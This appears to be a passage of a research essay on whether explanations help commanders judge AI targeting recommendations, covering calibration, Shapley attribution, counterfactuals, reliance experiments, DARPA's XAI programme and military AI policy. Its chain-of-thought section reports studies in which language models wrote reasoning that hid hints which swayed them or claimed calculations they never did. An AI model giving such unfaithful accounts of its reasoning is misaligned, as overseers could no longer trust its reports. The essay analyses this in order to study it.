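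| Written reasons | A paragraph on the heat, the site and the enemy's habits | What case can be made for the nomination? | Did these reasons produce the score? |

The commander would learn only from the source evidence that the location record is, say, six weeks old. But that evidence wouldn't show that the software gave this old record more weight than a heat reading from ten minutes ago.

A confidence score can be accurate on average but misleading when an analyst disagrees with the recommendation, which is when a commander most needs it. For example, if a system gives 100 nominations a score of 0.90 and 90 of them are right, the score is well calibrated overall. But an analyst might agree with 85 of them, of which 84 are right, and disagree with the other 15, of which only 6 are right. The nominations the analyst disagrees with would then be right 40% of the time, despite their scores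 of 0.90.

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, found a similar weakness in a trivia tournament that teamed 23 experienced players with 16 AI agents. When people and AI disagreed, choosing an answer by the AI's stated confidence did little better than chance. Given a clue about a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat, one agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence, but the right answer was Christ. Trivia is very different from targeting, but a commander also examines a score most closely when someone on the staff doubts it.

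### Dividing the score between heat and location

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit for a result. One common method uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a payoff among cooperating players. For the truck, the calculation starts with the score the software would give it for each combination of features.

| Features available | Score |
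| --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Heat signature only | 0.30 |
| Location only | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.90 |

The amount heat adds to the score depends on the order in which the features are added. Heat raises the score from 0.10 to 0.30 if it is added first, a gain of 0.20, and from 0.50 to 0.90 if it is added after location, a gain of 0.40. Its Shapley value is the average of these two gains, 0.30. Location adds 0.40 if it comes first and 0.60 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.50. The two values sum to 0.80, the difference between the score with both features and the score with neither.

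For n features, the value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in the set, and v(S) is the score with only those features. This is the average gain from adding the feature, over all possible orders. Two features need four scores, but 20 features need more than a million, so in practice software usually estimates the values from a sample.

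The commander learns that location mattered most, but not whether the location record is current. Even if the launchers left that site a month ago, location still gets 0.50, because the calculation measures only how the software used the record.

A commander also can't tell from the Shapley values alone what the score would be if the staff threw out the location record. In the table it would fall from 0.90 to 0.30. A commander who subtracted location's value of 0.50 might expect 0.40, but heat adds less on its own than it does alongside location. In another system, heat alone might score 0.40 and location alone 0.60, with the other two scores unchanged. The Shapley values would again be 0.30 for heat and 0.50 for location, but dropping the location record would leave a score of 0.40. Two systems can therefore produce the same attribution and respond differently to the same correction.

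Engineers also have to decide what "without heat" means, since most models can't run with an input missing. They might substitute the average heat of all vehicles in the area. If most of those vehicles have their engines running, the truck's heat will get less credit than if most are parked and cold. The attribution depends on this choice, which a commander would probably never see.

For images, attribution often takes the form of a heatmap, which colours the parts of the picture that influenced the label. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, describes an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in which a program produced two heatmaps for one picture of a dog. One marked the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other marked the evidence for a transverse flute, but they looked almost the same. An analyst who saw a heatmap centred on the truck would likewise learn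 that the truck had influenced the label, but not what about it suggested a launcher. A heatmap is more useful when it highlights the wrong place, such as the warehouse roof.

### What would reverse the result, and what happened before

Suppose the software nominates anything that scores at least 0.60. The truck would score 0.30 without the location record and 0.50 without the matching heat signature, so removing either one would cancel the nomination. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. A more specific one is that the software would not have nominated the truck if the truck had been parked 400 metres further east, outside the recorded site.

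Knowing the smallest change that would reverse a nomination gives the commander something to act on. Moving a truck 400 metres doesn't make it a different vehicle, so if that move would reverse the nomination, the staff know to review it, starting with the location record. But someone has to decide how to measure "smallest", for example whether 400 metres is a smaller change than five degrees of engine heat. There may also be many small changes that would reverse the result, and if the software displays only one, the staff may check the heat reading when the location record is the real problem.

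Past cases are easier to grasp, because officers already reason from them. If four of the five most similar nominations turned out to be launchers, that result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to over 99%, and the evidence is even weaker if all four were at this same warehouse. The record is also skewed toward accepted nominations, because when an officer rejects one, often nobody finds out what the object was.

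### Plausible accounts and faithful ones

The written reasons will probably be the easiest of the six to read, but they have the loosest connection to the score. An account is plausible if it makes sense to the reader, and faithful if it describes what the model did. A Shapley value is tied to the model's behaviour because it comes from running the model, whereas a language model can write a plausible paragraph about launchers and warehouses whatever produced the 0.90. If a vision model detects the truck and a separate language model writes the summary, the language model can only write what would be a good reason for nominating such a truck, unless the software passes on details of how the vision model reached its score.

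Many language models also write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, which often improves the answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set three conditions for calling such a chain faithful: its steps must be sound, the conclusion must depend on them, and they must include everything relevant that influenced the conclusion. The first condition is strange for a commander, because if the software nominated the truck for a bad reason, a true account of that reason would fail the condition, yet the commander would need that account to reject the nomination.

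Barez and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treated the chains as a way to interpret the model. Of the 27 papers on autonomous systems, 17 did.

### How far models' written reasoning reflects their computation

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) compares what a model wrote with what happened inside it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one path through the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. Asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught at school, carrying the 1. When a problem needed the square root of 0.64, the model's written steps were faithful, and the researchers found signs inside the network of the intermediate step it described. When a problem needed the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes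 claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. This is strong evidence, but only about a few short examples. This way of examining a model captures only a fraction of the computation, and a prompt of a few dozen words takes several hours of human work, so no staff could use it before a strike.

A test that is easier to run puts a hint in the question, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and checks whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint when the hint changes its answer. Barez and colleagues cite mention rates of about 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the test on 12 models with public weights, including DeepSeek-R1, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. The models mentioned the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of the cases where it had changed their answer. Training method and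 model family predicted the rate better than model size did.

These percentages depend on how the cases are classified. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart, and that some of the methods agreed barely more often than chance on hints about someone's opinion. A missing hint also doesn't prove the rest of the account false, since any short summary leaves things out.

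In targeting, though, this omission could be serious. Suppose an analyst has typed "probably a launcher" in the file, and the language model agrees. If each is right 80% of the time, they judge independently, and the object was equally likely to be a launcher or not beforehand, their agreement raises the probability that it is a launcher to about 94%. If the model adopted the analyst's opinion, the probability is still 80%. A commander who reads the model's reasons and finds no mention of the note will count the analyst's opinion twice.

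Which text the commander reads also matters. Many models write a long private draft before the answer that users see, and a summary on a commander's screen is more like that answer than the draft. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases in which 12 models had followed a misleading hint. Someone who read only the final answers would have missed the hint's influence in more than half of these cases. In 11.8% of them, neither the draft nor the answer mentioned the hint.

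Models sometimes give unfaithful reasoning without planted hints, too. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether a river in India lies south of a salt flat in Argentina, it compared hemispheres and correctly answered no. When they asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it often argued that the comparison made no sense across continents and wrongly answered no again. They classed 13% of pairs as unfaithful for the worst model, GPT-4o-mini, and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

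Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore looks poor in the hint test and excellent here, mainly because the tests count different things. The hint test covers only cases where something is known to have swayed the model, while Arcuschin and colleagues counted every pair of questions and set a strict threshold for calling a pair unfaithful. They also concede that rewording a question may change which facts a model recalls, so some of these contradictions may not be rationalisations. A staff could still use the method by asking the model whether the truck is a launcher rather than a crane, and also whether it is a crane rather than a launcher. If the model said yes to both, the staff would have good reason to ignore its written explanation for either answer.

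Even when every step is relevant to the problem, a reader may not be able to tell which one decided the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this on maths problems. They stopped a model after each step, let it finish 50 times from that point, and counted how often it reached the same answer. In one solution, two steps looked much alike because the model wondered in both whether it had made a mistake. The first changed nothing, while the second raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to 94%. Other language models could only partly identify the important steps from the text. Training helped them a lot on solutions with wrong answers, but much less on correct ones. The models that wrote the solutions were small, so the exact results may not carry over to larger ones.

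Researchers are developing ways to test whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more self-consistent, describes changing the factors presented as decisive and checking whether the answer changes as expected. If the written reasons for recommending the truck stress its heat signature, the staff could rerun the case with a cold engine. If the answer stayed the same, heat was not decisive. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) describes a search for signs of unfaithful reasoning in the network's internal states that found differences across many layers rather than in one place. None of these studies used targeting data, and the language models in military systems may do better or worse.

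### Who needs which explanation

Wood argues that explanations mainly help the engineers who design and repair a system. He writes that people who use it in combat need to predict when it will work, and that they can learn to do so by training with it, much as soldiers work with animals whose reasoning they can't follow. He also worries that explanations will make armies think anyone with general training can operate any system.

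Much of his argument depends on how little time commanders may have. A short explanation leaves out the subtle factors, and someone with a minute to decide cannot use a long one. This is convincing for dynamic targeting and for the autonomous weapons he mostly has in mind, but less so for a planned air strike, where the staff have about three days. A commander also could not learn from training with the software that a particular location record is six weeks old.

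An analyst who checks hundreds of labels needs to see the original image beside the yellow box, and needs a warning when conditions differ from those in the tests. An operator who passes the target on needs to know whether an analyst has confirmed it. Showing them Shapley values for every truck would mostly slow both of them down.

The commander needs to know how old the evidence is, whether anyone has identified the truck without the software's help, and what further check could change the decision. The source evidence and the counterfactual are more useful for this than a list of weights.

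A military lawyer has to judge facts about the truck, such as what it is, how the enemy uses it and who is nearby. The 0.50 that location contributed to a score is not such a fact, regardless of any legal duty on commanders to give reasons. The lawyer does need to know which statements in the file came from software, because "the truck is a launcher" may be an observation or someone's wording of a 0.90 score.

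Testers can learn much more from attribution than a commander can, because they can apply it to thousands of cases and find patterns that a single case can't reveal. If location gets most of the credit in nearly every case, the software may have learned to recognise launch sites instead of launchers, and it will fail when the enemy moves.

An investigator reviewing a strike needs traceability, the ability to reconstruct which data, model version and human decisions led to it. Shapley values computed after the model has been retrained will describe the wrong version, and a language model asked again for its reasons may write different ones. The system therefore has to save the inputs, the model version, the score and what was on the commander's screen at the time. Young's results are a reason to save the language model's draft as well.

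### DARPA's explainable AI programme

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, formulated its explainable AI programme in 2015, before Project Maven existed, and ran the research from 2017 to 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*). The goal was to help users understand, appropriately trust and effectively manage AI systems.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a briefing for researchers who might bid (Gunning, 2016), lists the questions a user might ask about a system: why it did something, why it didn't do something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it and how to correct an error. Attribution and counterfactuals address the first two. The next three concern the system's general behaviour, so a user can't answer them from an explanation of one recommendation without test results.

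The agency planned to fund about 8 to 12 teams to build explainable systems, each at roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year, and one more team to study the psychology of explanation. The teams building systems could modify deep learning so that it learned features people could understand, build models with a readable structure, or treat any model as a black box and infer an approximate explanation from its behavior. One of the two test problems resembled targeting. In it, an analyst searches a huge collection of images and other data, the system recommends items with reasons, and the analyst decides which to pursue and which are false alarms.

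Gunning proposed measuring whether users liked an explanation separately from whether they could predict the system's behaviour, did the task better and trusted the system appropriately. This matters because a fluent paragraph about the truck could please a commander without improving any of the other measures. By July 2021 the programme's user studies had involved 12,700 participants, according to DARPA slides published by the National Academies.

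### Does explainability cost accuracy?

Gunning's briefing also included a chart that arranged learning methods by accuracy and explainability, with deep learning at one end and decision trees at the other. The chart illustrates the idea that a more explainable model has to be less accurate, but it labels explainability "notional" and doesn't plot measurements. The programme aimed to make models more explainable while keeping their performance high, which would be pointless if greater explainability always reduced performance. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's web page, describes giving developers a range of options across a "performance-versus-explainability trade space".

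Most of the explanations of the truck do not reduce the model's accuracy, because calculating Shapley values, displaying the footage or finding similar cases does not change the model's weights. But these explanations take computing time and the staff's attention, and they may mislead.

The claim is more plausible when developers replace an opaque model with one that people can read, but even then it depends on the inputs. Wood points out that close-in guns for missile defence rely mainly on an incoming object's speed and heading, and an opaque model may add little to a clear rule about two numbers. The step that scores the truck is just as simple, because the four scores in the table above describe it completely. But a readable model would probably do worse at recognising a launcher's heat signature in raw sensor data. Developers can combine an opaque detector with a readable final step,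 which would at least let the staff see how much the nomination depends on an old record.

Language models don't fit the chart well either. Writing out their steps tends to make them more accurate and their answers easier to read, although the steps may not be faithful to how the model reached its answer. In tests by Arcuschin and colleagues, one version of Claude was unfaithful on 1.84% of question pairs and another on only 0.45%, but their accuracy was broadly similar.

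When a readable model is less accurate than an opaque one, a commander should compare the nominations that remain after staff have checked them. Suppose an opaque model gets 92 nominations in 100 right, and analysts can't tell which eight are wrong. A readable model gets 88 right, but its reasons let analysts throw out 9 of the 12 errors, along with 3 good nominations. That leaves 85 right and 3 wrong, so almost 97% of the remaining nominations are right. A commander who needs 95% could then use the readable model but not the opaque one. This holds only if analysts do catch errors this way, which takes experiments to establish, and only if the loss of accuracy is small. If the readable model got 80 right, the same checking would leave about 77 right and 5 wrong, or 94%, and the commander could use neither model.

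## Whether explanations make reliance more accurate

A system's explanation may help an analyst spot a mistake in its reasoning, or it may make the mistake more convincing. Researchers who measure success with a trust questionnaire could count the convinced analyst as a success and the analyst who caught the mistake as a failure. Explanations make reliance more accurate only if people follow right advice more often or wrong advice less often, without getting worse at the other.

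An experiment therefore has to measure separately how often people follow right recommendations and how often they follow wrong ones. For example, a system might recommend 100 strikes, 80 of them correctly, to an officer who follows 80% of the right recommendations and 50% of the wrong ones. After the developers add explanations, the officer follows 90% of the right ones and 67% of the wrong ones. Correct decisions rise from 74 to about 79 in 100, so the explanations would appear to work in a study that measured only overall accuracy. But the officer also orders about 13 mistaken strikes instead of 10.

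Psychologists measure how well someone tells good cases from bad with a statistic called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of right advice the person follows, F is the share of wrong advice the person follows, and z converts each share into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. For this officer, d′ is 0.84 both before and after. The explanations made the officer readier to say yes and no better at judging the advice. The change is still worth having if a mistaken strike is less than about 2.4 times as bad as a missed target, because the officer gains eight valid strikes for 3.4 more mistaken ones.

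### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare*, by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky (Journal of Conflict Resolution, published online July 2026), tested explanations in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. For both experiments, the researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of a real decision-support system for targeting. Participants assessed simulated targets using intelligence from either an AI system or human analysts, according to the University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*.

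In a study described by Shereshevsky (2026) in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, participants were less willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from the AI, especially when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The gap disappeared when they received more detailed information. Shereshevsky adds that the team found "no evidence of automation bias" and that this is a single study with clear limitations. The paper's abstract, which the security writer Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, makes stronger claims. It reports strong evidence of aversion to algorithms, and claims that "explainable AI" features reduced the aversion and led people to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully. Neither account gives the size of the effects.

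The "explanation" was probably source evidence. Shereshevsky calls it more detailed information, and an anonymous reader who commented on Schneier's post, citing the paper's figures, describes three points of source data in the second study's scenarios. If that is right, participants could see some of the evidence behind the nomination, but not how the software had weighed it. The result would support showing a commander the footage and the dated location record, but would be little evidence about the effect of showing Shapley values or a language model's written reasons.

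The reader's description also suggests that the extra data appeared throughout the second experiment and not in the first. If so, the evidence for its effect comes from comparing two experiments, whose participants or scenarios may have differed in other ways, rather than from comparing randomly assigned groups. Chance could also explain some of the change. If each experiment had about 1,000 people, split evenly between two groups and making one decision each, the estimated gap between the groups would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. An estimated gap of eight points would be statistically significant and one of four wouldn't, though the same true gap could easily produce both.

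Lower approval for AI is algorithm aversion only if the AI deserves as much reliance as the analysts. An officer who believes that analysts are right 96% of the time and software 92% of the time may be applying the same threshold to each. If a mistaken strike in open country is five times as bad as a correct strike is good, the officer should approve any recommendation that is more than 83% likely to be right, so both pass. If a mistaken strike in a crowded street is 19 times as bad, the threshold is 95%, and only the analysts' recommendation passes. The gap in approval between AI and people would then widen with collateral damage, as it did in the experiment, even if officers had no special dislike of machines. More detail could also close the gap for a good reason, because an officer who can see the evidence has less need to guess how reliable its source is.

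The project's finding about automation bias is also limited. Participants did not defer more to AI than to human analysts, but they could still have relied on the AI too much. Suppose only 60% of the recommendations from each source were right, and participants approved 80% of the AI's and 90% of the analysts'. They would have deferred less to the AI than to the analysts, but still approved far too many of its recommendations.

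### Why approval rates cannot show calibration

Neither Shereshevsky's summary nor the abstract mentions wrong recommendations. If every target was valid, or if the scenarios had no right answer, the study can't show whether explanations made reliance more accurate. Even if some recommendations were wrong, the overall approval rate alone wouldn't show this. In an invented example, an AI makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. Participants approve 60 without source data and 70 with it, the same number they approve from human analysts.

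| | Right recommendations approved (of 80) | Wrong recommendations approved (of 20) | Total approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without source data | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| With it: better at spotting errors | 66 | 4 | 70 |
| With it: readier to approve anything | 58 | 12 | 70 |
| With it: mostly persuaded by errors | 52 | 18 | 70 |

The gap between AI and analysts closes in each of the last three rows, though the number of mistaken strikes ranges from 4 to 18.

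According to the same comment on Schneier's post, a second-hand summary of the paper's regressions, approval was higher among men, conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary. None of these traits makes a target more likely to be valid. If the summary is accurate, some of the variation in approval had nothing to do with judging the intelligence, which is another reason for caution about approval rates.

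The researchers could test this with a small addition to their replica: include some targets that the source data contradicts, such as one with a six-week-old location record, and randomly assign which participants see that data. If those who saw it approved more of the sound nominations and rejected more of the contradicted ones, explanations would have made their reliance more accurate. The abstract's phrase about more thoughtful evaluations would mean more if the study had measured something like this.

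### Aversion in the survey, quick approvals in Gaza

The finding of aversion seems to contradict reports that Israeli officers approved Lavender's targets in seconds. The participants also came from the Israeli military, so differences between national armies can't explain the contrast.

Both findings may still be true. Survey participants have little reason to hurry, and another commenter on Schneier's blog suggests they may be more careful because researchers are watching. Officers in Gaza worked through lists that their superiors had already approved for use. According to *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026), two sources also alleged that early rules allowed strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians alongside one junior operative. If so, commanders had already settled the question of civilian deaths, which made survey participants hesitate most. Officers who approved AI targets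 in 20 seconds may also have approved human analysts' targets just as fast.

The survey's result also depended on participants knowing that the intelligence came from AI. Some senior Israeli commanders reportedly received intelligence without that label. An officer who thinks of Lavender as a database, as the military describes it, may not feel the aversion participants showed towards a system presented as AI. The survey is good evidence that deference to AI isn't automatic, but weak evidence about what officers did in the first weeks of the war.

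### What civilian experiments found

Accuracy is easier to measure in civilian experiments, because the researchers know the right answer. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021), an influential early example, reports a series of tests in which a total of 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model. Some saw how the model used each feature of the apartment, while others saw only its estimate. Participants who saw the workings of a model with few features were better at predicting its output, but they didn't follow it more closely. People who saw a model's workings were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because the extra information overloaded them. An explanation can therefore help people understand a model while making them worse at catching its errors.

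A recent experiment with used cars is closer to targeting because the AI combined two kinds of evidence. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge car prices with AI advice based on photographs and technical specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the AI's separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications. Half of each group also received explanations in ordinary language. The advice was right 75% of the time, whether or not the two assessments agreed.

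Explanations raised the study's measure of appropriate reliance by roughly two to four points. But participants overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without them (40.0%). The improvement came from following more advice, which raises accuracy when most of the advice is right. If people follow all advice one percentage point more often and 75% of it is right, their accuracy rises by 0.5 points. If bad weather cuts the system's accuracy to 40%, the same increase in compliance lowers their accuracy by 0.2 points. An explanation that improves measured reliance in a test can therefore reduce accuracy after a distribution shift.

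Showing the separate assessments also made people follow the advice more, but only when the assessments agreed. When they disagreed, people's decisions didn't change. Mishra and colleagues conclude that people treat visible agreement as proof. That is a little harsh, since two independent sources that agree usually do deserve more confidence than one, and participants had no obvious way to know that the researchers had deliberately made agreement uninformative. Agreement can be just as uninformative in targeting. A heat reading and a camera image may both indicate a launcher because an enemy has built a heated decoy to fool both, and a location record may come from the same informant as the report that seems to confirm it. A display that shows two sources in agreement should therefore also show whether they are independent.

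People have some ability to tell good advice from bad. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants whose first answer was wrong switched to the AI's right answer 48% of the time, and those whose first answer was right switched to its wrong answer 34% of the time. Their ability to tell right advice from wrong was therefore weak (a d′ of about 0.36). At those rates, participants would do better than both someone who never switched and someone who always switched only if the AI was right in between about 41% and 56% of disagreements. Below that range, never switching would be more accurate, and above it, always switching would be. To widen the range much, an explanation has to improve people's ability to judge the advice.

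Mishra and colleagues cite two reviews of earlier work with similar results. One covered 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone. The other, a meta-analysis, found that AI advice improved people's performance but that adding explanations brought no further gain. These are averages over very different tasks and explanations, and an average near zero can include some explanations that help and others that hurt. Two of the experiments they summarise had better results. In one, explanations that showed which features mattered led people to follow more of the correct advice without following more of the wrong advice. In the other, inconsistencies within an explanation made people rely less on the wrong outputs specifically.

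### When an explanation helps people catch errors

An explanation can help someone judge a recommendation only if it tends to look different when the recommendation is wrong. If a language model can write a fluent paragraph for every nomination, fluency doesn't help distinguish good nominations from bad ones. If 80% of all nominations are right, a nomination with a fluent paragraph still has an 80% chance of being right.

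The date on a location record may be much more informative. Assume that the record is less than a week old for 85% of right nominations and 20% of wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a nomination with a fresh record is right is

(0.8 × 0.85) / (0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.20) = 94%,

while for one with an older record it falls to 43%. A commander who sees the date can treat the two groups differently. These rates are invented, and testers would have to find the real ones by comparing explanations of right and wrong nominations. That would be a useful test for any explanation before it goes on a commander's screen, and it needs no human participants.

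Even an informative explanation helps little if checking it takes too long. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), describes five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. The researchers argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. When the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to verify, people followed fewer wrong answers. When checking the explanation took about as much effort as solving the maze, it helped much less. Mishra and colleagues similarly conclude from other studies that reliance depends more on whether a person can verify a claim than on whether it comes with an explanation.

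Targeting staffs can quickly run out of time to review targets. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* reports that Israel's former military chief Aviv Kochavi said the Gospel produced 100 targets in one day during the May 2021 operation in Gaza. If one officer had to check all of them in a 12-hour shift, each would get about seven minutes. That is enough for a three-minute look at the source evidence, but if each check took 20 minutes, the officer could complete only 36. The officer would have to decide on the other 64 using explanations readable at a glance, or with no explanation at all.

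People who trust a system most may also be the least likely to check it. *Show me the evidence* (2026) studied people checking factual claims with an AI that could provide written explanations and the underlying evidence. Participants who trusted the AI more agreed with its advice more often, and they used its explanations more and the evidence less. One sceptic wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". The relationship was weak, with trust accounting for about 8% of the variation in use of evidence, and some people may have lost trust because they had checked. But the finding suggests a problem with putting source documents behind an optional button, because officers prone to automation bias may be less likely to press it.

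Software can make people think before they accept advice, for example by asking for their own answer first. Mishra and colleagues cite research finding that such "cognitive forcing" reduces overreliance but requires more effort. The aircraft experiment at West Point had this safeguard, since cadets identified the aircraft before they saw any advice. An analyst who sees Maven's yellow box has the machine's answer from the start, so the experiment may have understated automation bias in real targeting.

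Written explanations are most likely to mislead when the reader has neither the means nor the time to check them, as with a paragraph about what an enemy intends. Linking each claim to a dated source would make such a paragraph safer, though staff under pressure might take the presence of links as proof.

### Learning where a system fails

An explanation can also describe the system's general limits, so that people know when to be careful before they see a particular recommendation. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested this with 418 people in Britain who judged an AI's assessments of skin lesions. Every participant saw the same kind of display, with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a heatmap of the image. Beforehand, one group saw no examples, and three others saw confident predictions, unconfident predictions or one of each. A fifth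 group also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the AI's answer.

Only the warning about this weakness affected how closely people's case-by-case ratings matched the AI's performance, and only on some measures of performance. Good and bad examples made no reliable difference. People also didn't become better calibrated over the 15 cases, which suggests that officers may not learn a system's weaknesses from a short demonstration.

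The cases people saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated their trust was, compared with about 3% for what they learned beforehand. Ventura and colleagues infer that participants noticed differences in the AI's quality. But part of the 31% could be an artefact. Even if everyone had rated every prediction at 70%, their calibration would have varied with how accurate the AI was on the cases they saw. The cases explained only about 6% of the variation in the ratings themselves, which is better evidence of what people noticed. The study also measured judgements rather than decisions, so it can't show whether the warning would have changed whom anyone sent to a doctor.

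Choosing examples for what they reveal may work better than choosing them just because they are good or bad. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), people gave feedback to a software agent that moved around a simple grid, then compared its behaviour before and after an update. They tended to assume that their feedback had improved it. Some saw no demonstration, some saw both versions in the same situation or in random ones, and some saw situations chosen to bring out informative differences. The last group were significantly better at telling whether the update had helped or harmed the agent. A grid game is very different from a battlefield, but developers retraining a detector could copy the method with little effort by showing analysts a dozen images on which the old and new versions disagree, including some that the new version gets wrong.

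### RELAX and its predecessors

The US Air Force has paid for an explanation system that its developer says passes much of this test. Charles River Analytics, which took part in DARPA's explainable AI programme, won a $1.8 million contract to build RELAX (Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Explainability), which explains agents that learn strategies by trial and error. The company's announcement, *New AI framework aims to bring explainability to autonomous decision-making*, says the software links the agent's internal decisions to a dictionary of concepts that operators understand. The display also shows which features drove a decision and what the agent predicts will happen next.

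Jeff Druce, who leads the work, described user studies on a podcast summarised in the electronic-warfare magazine JED (*FTCN Replay*, 2025). His team built scenarios in which agents did well in some situations and badly in others. He said that explanations helped users understand how the agent worked, deploy it more appropriately and trust it more, and that all three results were statistically significant. The design is good because an agent that sometimes fails gives users a chance to misjudge it. The finding about deployment is the most relevant to reliance. But these are a developer's claims about its own product, and JED's account does not give the number of participants, the effect sizes or whether the users were military.

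Earlier work by the company makes the claim more plausible. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a study in which people played a version of the strategy game StarCraft II alongside AI helpers with known strengths and weaknesses. Players who received explanations understood the helpers better and performed better with them, while the researchers found no significant improvement without explanations. The researchers also had to overcome what they called "impressively wrong mental models", so the explanations may have had unusually large misunderstandings to correct. A commander may also have less chance to learn how a system behaves than a player has over many rounds, because the commander may see a given type of target only once.

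The company hasn't always used such a strict measure of success. Druce, Harradon and Tittle (2021) reported in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that explanations increased users' trust in an AI system and their acceptance of it. According to the announcement of RELAX, the framework is likewise expected to raise operators' trust, although Druce said on the podcast that the aim is appropriate trust, not blind faith. To show that explanations produce appropriate trust, the company would need to publish how often users, with and without explanations, sent the agent into situations where it does badly and held it back from situations where it does well.

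## What law and military policy require

The law could require explanations even if they don't reliably improve officers' decisions, because commanders are legally expected to have reasons for an attack. But most texts on military AI are policies or political promises, and the binding rules were written decades before the software.

The main source of those rules is the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians and civilian objects (distinction). They must not attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage (proportionality). They must also take precautions, including doing everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The United States never ratified the protocol, but it accepts the core of these rules as customary law, which binds states without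 a treaty. None of the rules mentions software. According to Lyngaas, the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limit on where armed forces can use AI in the steps before a strike.

### Directives and principles

| Text | Main requirement | Who has to follow it | Force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Directive 3000.09 (2012, revised 2023) | Weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | US defence department | Binding inside the department |
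| US AI ethical principles (2020) | AI must be "traceable", among other things | US defence department | Department policy |
| US military AI strategy (January 2026) | Fast adoption, and contracts that allow "any lawful use" | US defence department | Orders from the secretary |
| NATO AI strategy (2021, revised 2024) | "Explainability and Traceability" | NATO and its members | Political commitment |
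| JSP 936 (2024) | Relevant people must understand AI systems and their outputs | UK Ministry of Defence | Binding inside the ministry |
| Political Declaration on military AI (2023) | Auditable development and trained users | States that endorse it | Not binding |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Nothing for purely military systems | Companies and public bodies | Law, with a military exclusion |

All seven appear to remain in force in late 2026.

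Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate judgement, which for a missile-defence gun may mean deciding when to switch it on. It doesn't require a person to approve every attack, though people often quote it as if it did. Wood notes that the directive includes explainability as a relevant factor. But it covers weapons, not military software in general, though a system that finds and ranks targets for an operator can count as part of a semi-autonomous weapon. Maven is hard to place because it helps analysts read intelligence and can also send a firing order to artillery. If the directive doesn't cover the first function, its testing requirements don't apply to that function either.

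The American "traceable" principle requires that relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology, and that its methods, data sources and design documents are open to audit. Meeting this requirement does not ensure that a particular strike can be reconstructed, because a programme could have excellent development files and no record of what a commander saw before an attack.

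The strategy that Hegseth signed in January 2026 doesn't appear to repeal the principles, but it treats moving too slowly as a bigger risk than imperfect AI and calls for the newest commercial models to be in service within 30 days of their release. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, which would mean 100 a day for all 30 days. The "any lawful use" clause also prevents suppliers from setting their own limits, so restrictions on use depend more on the law and the department's internal rules.

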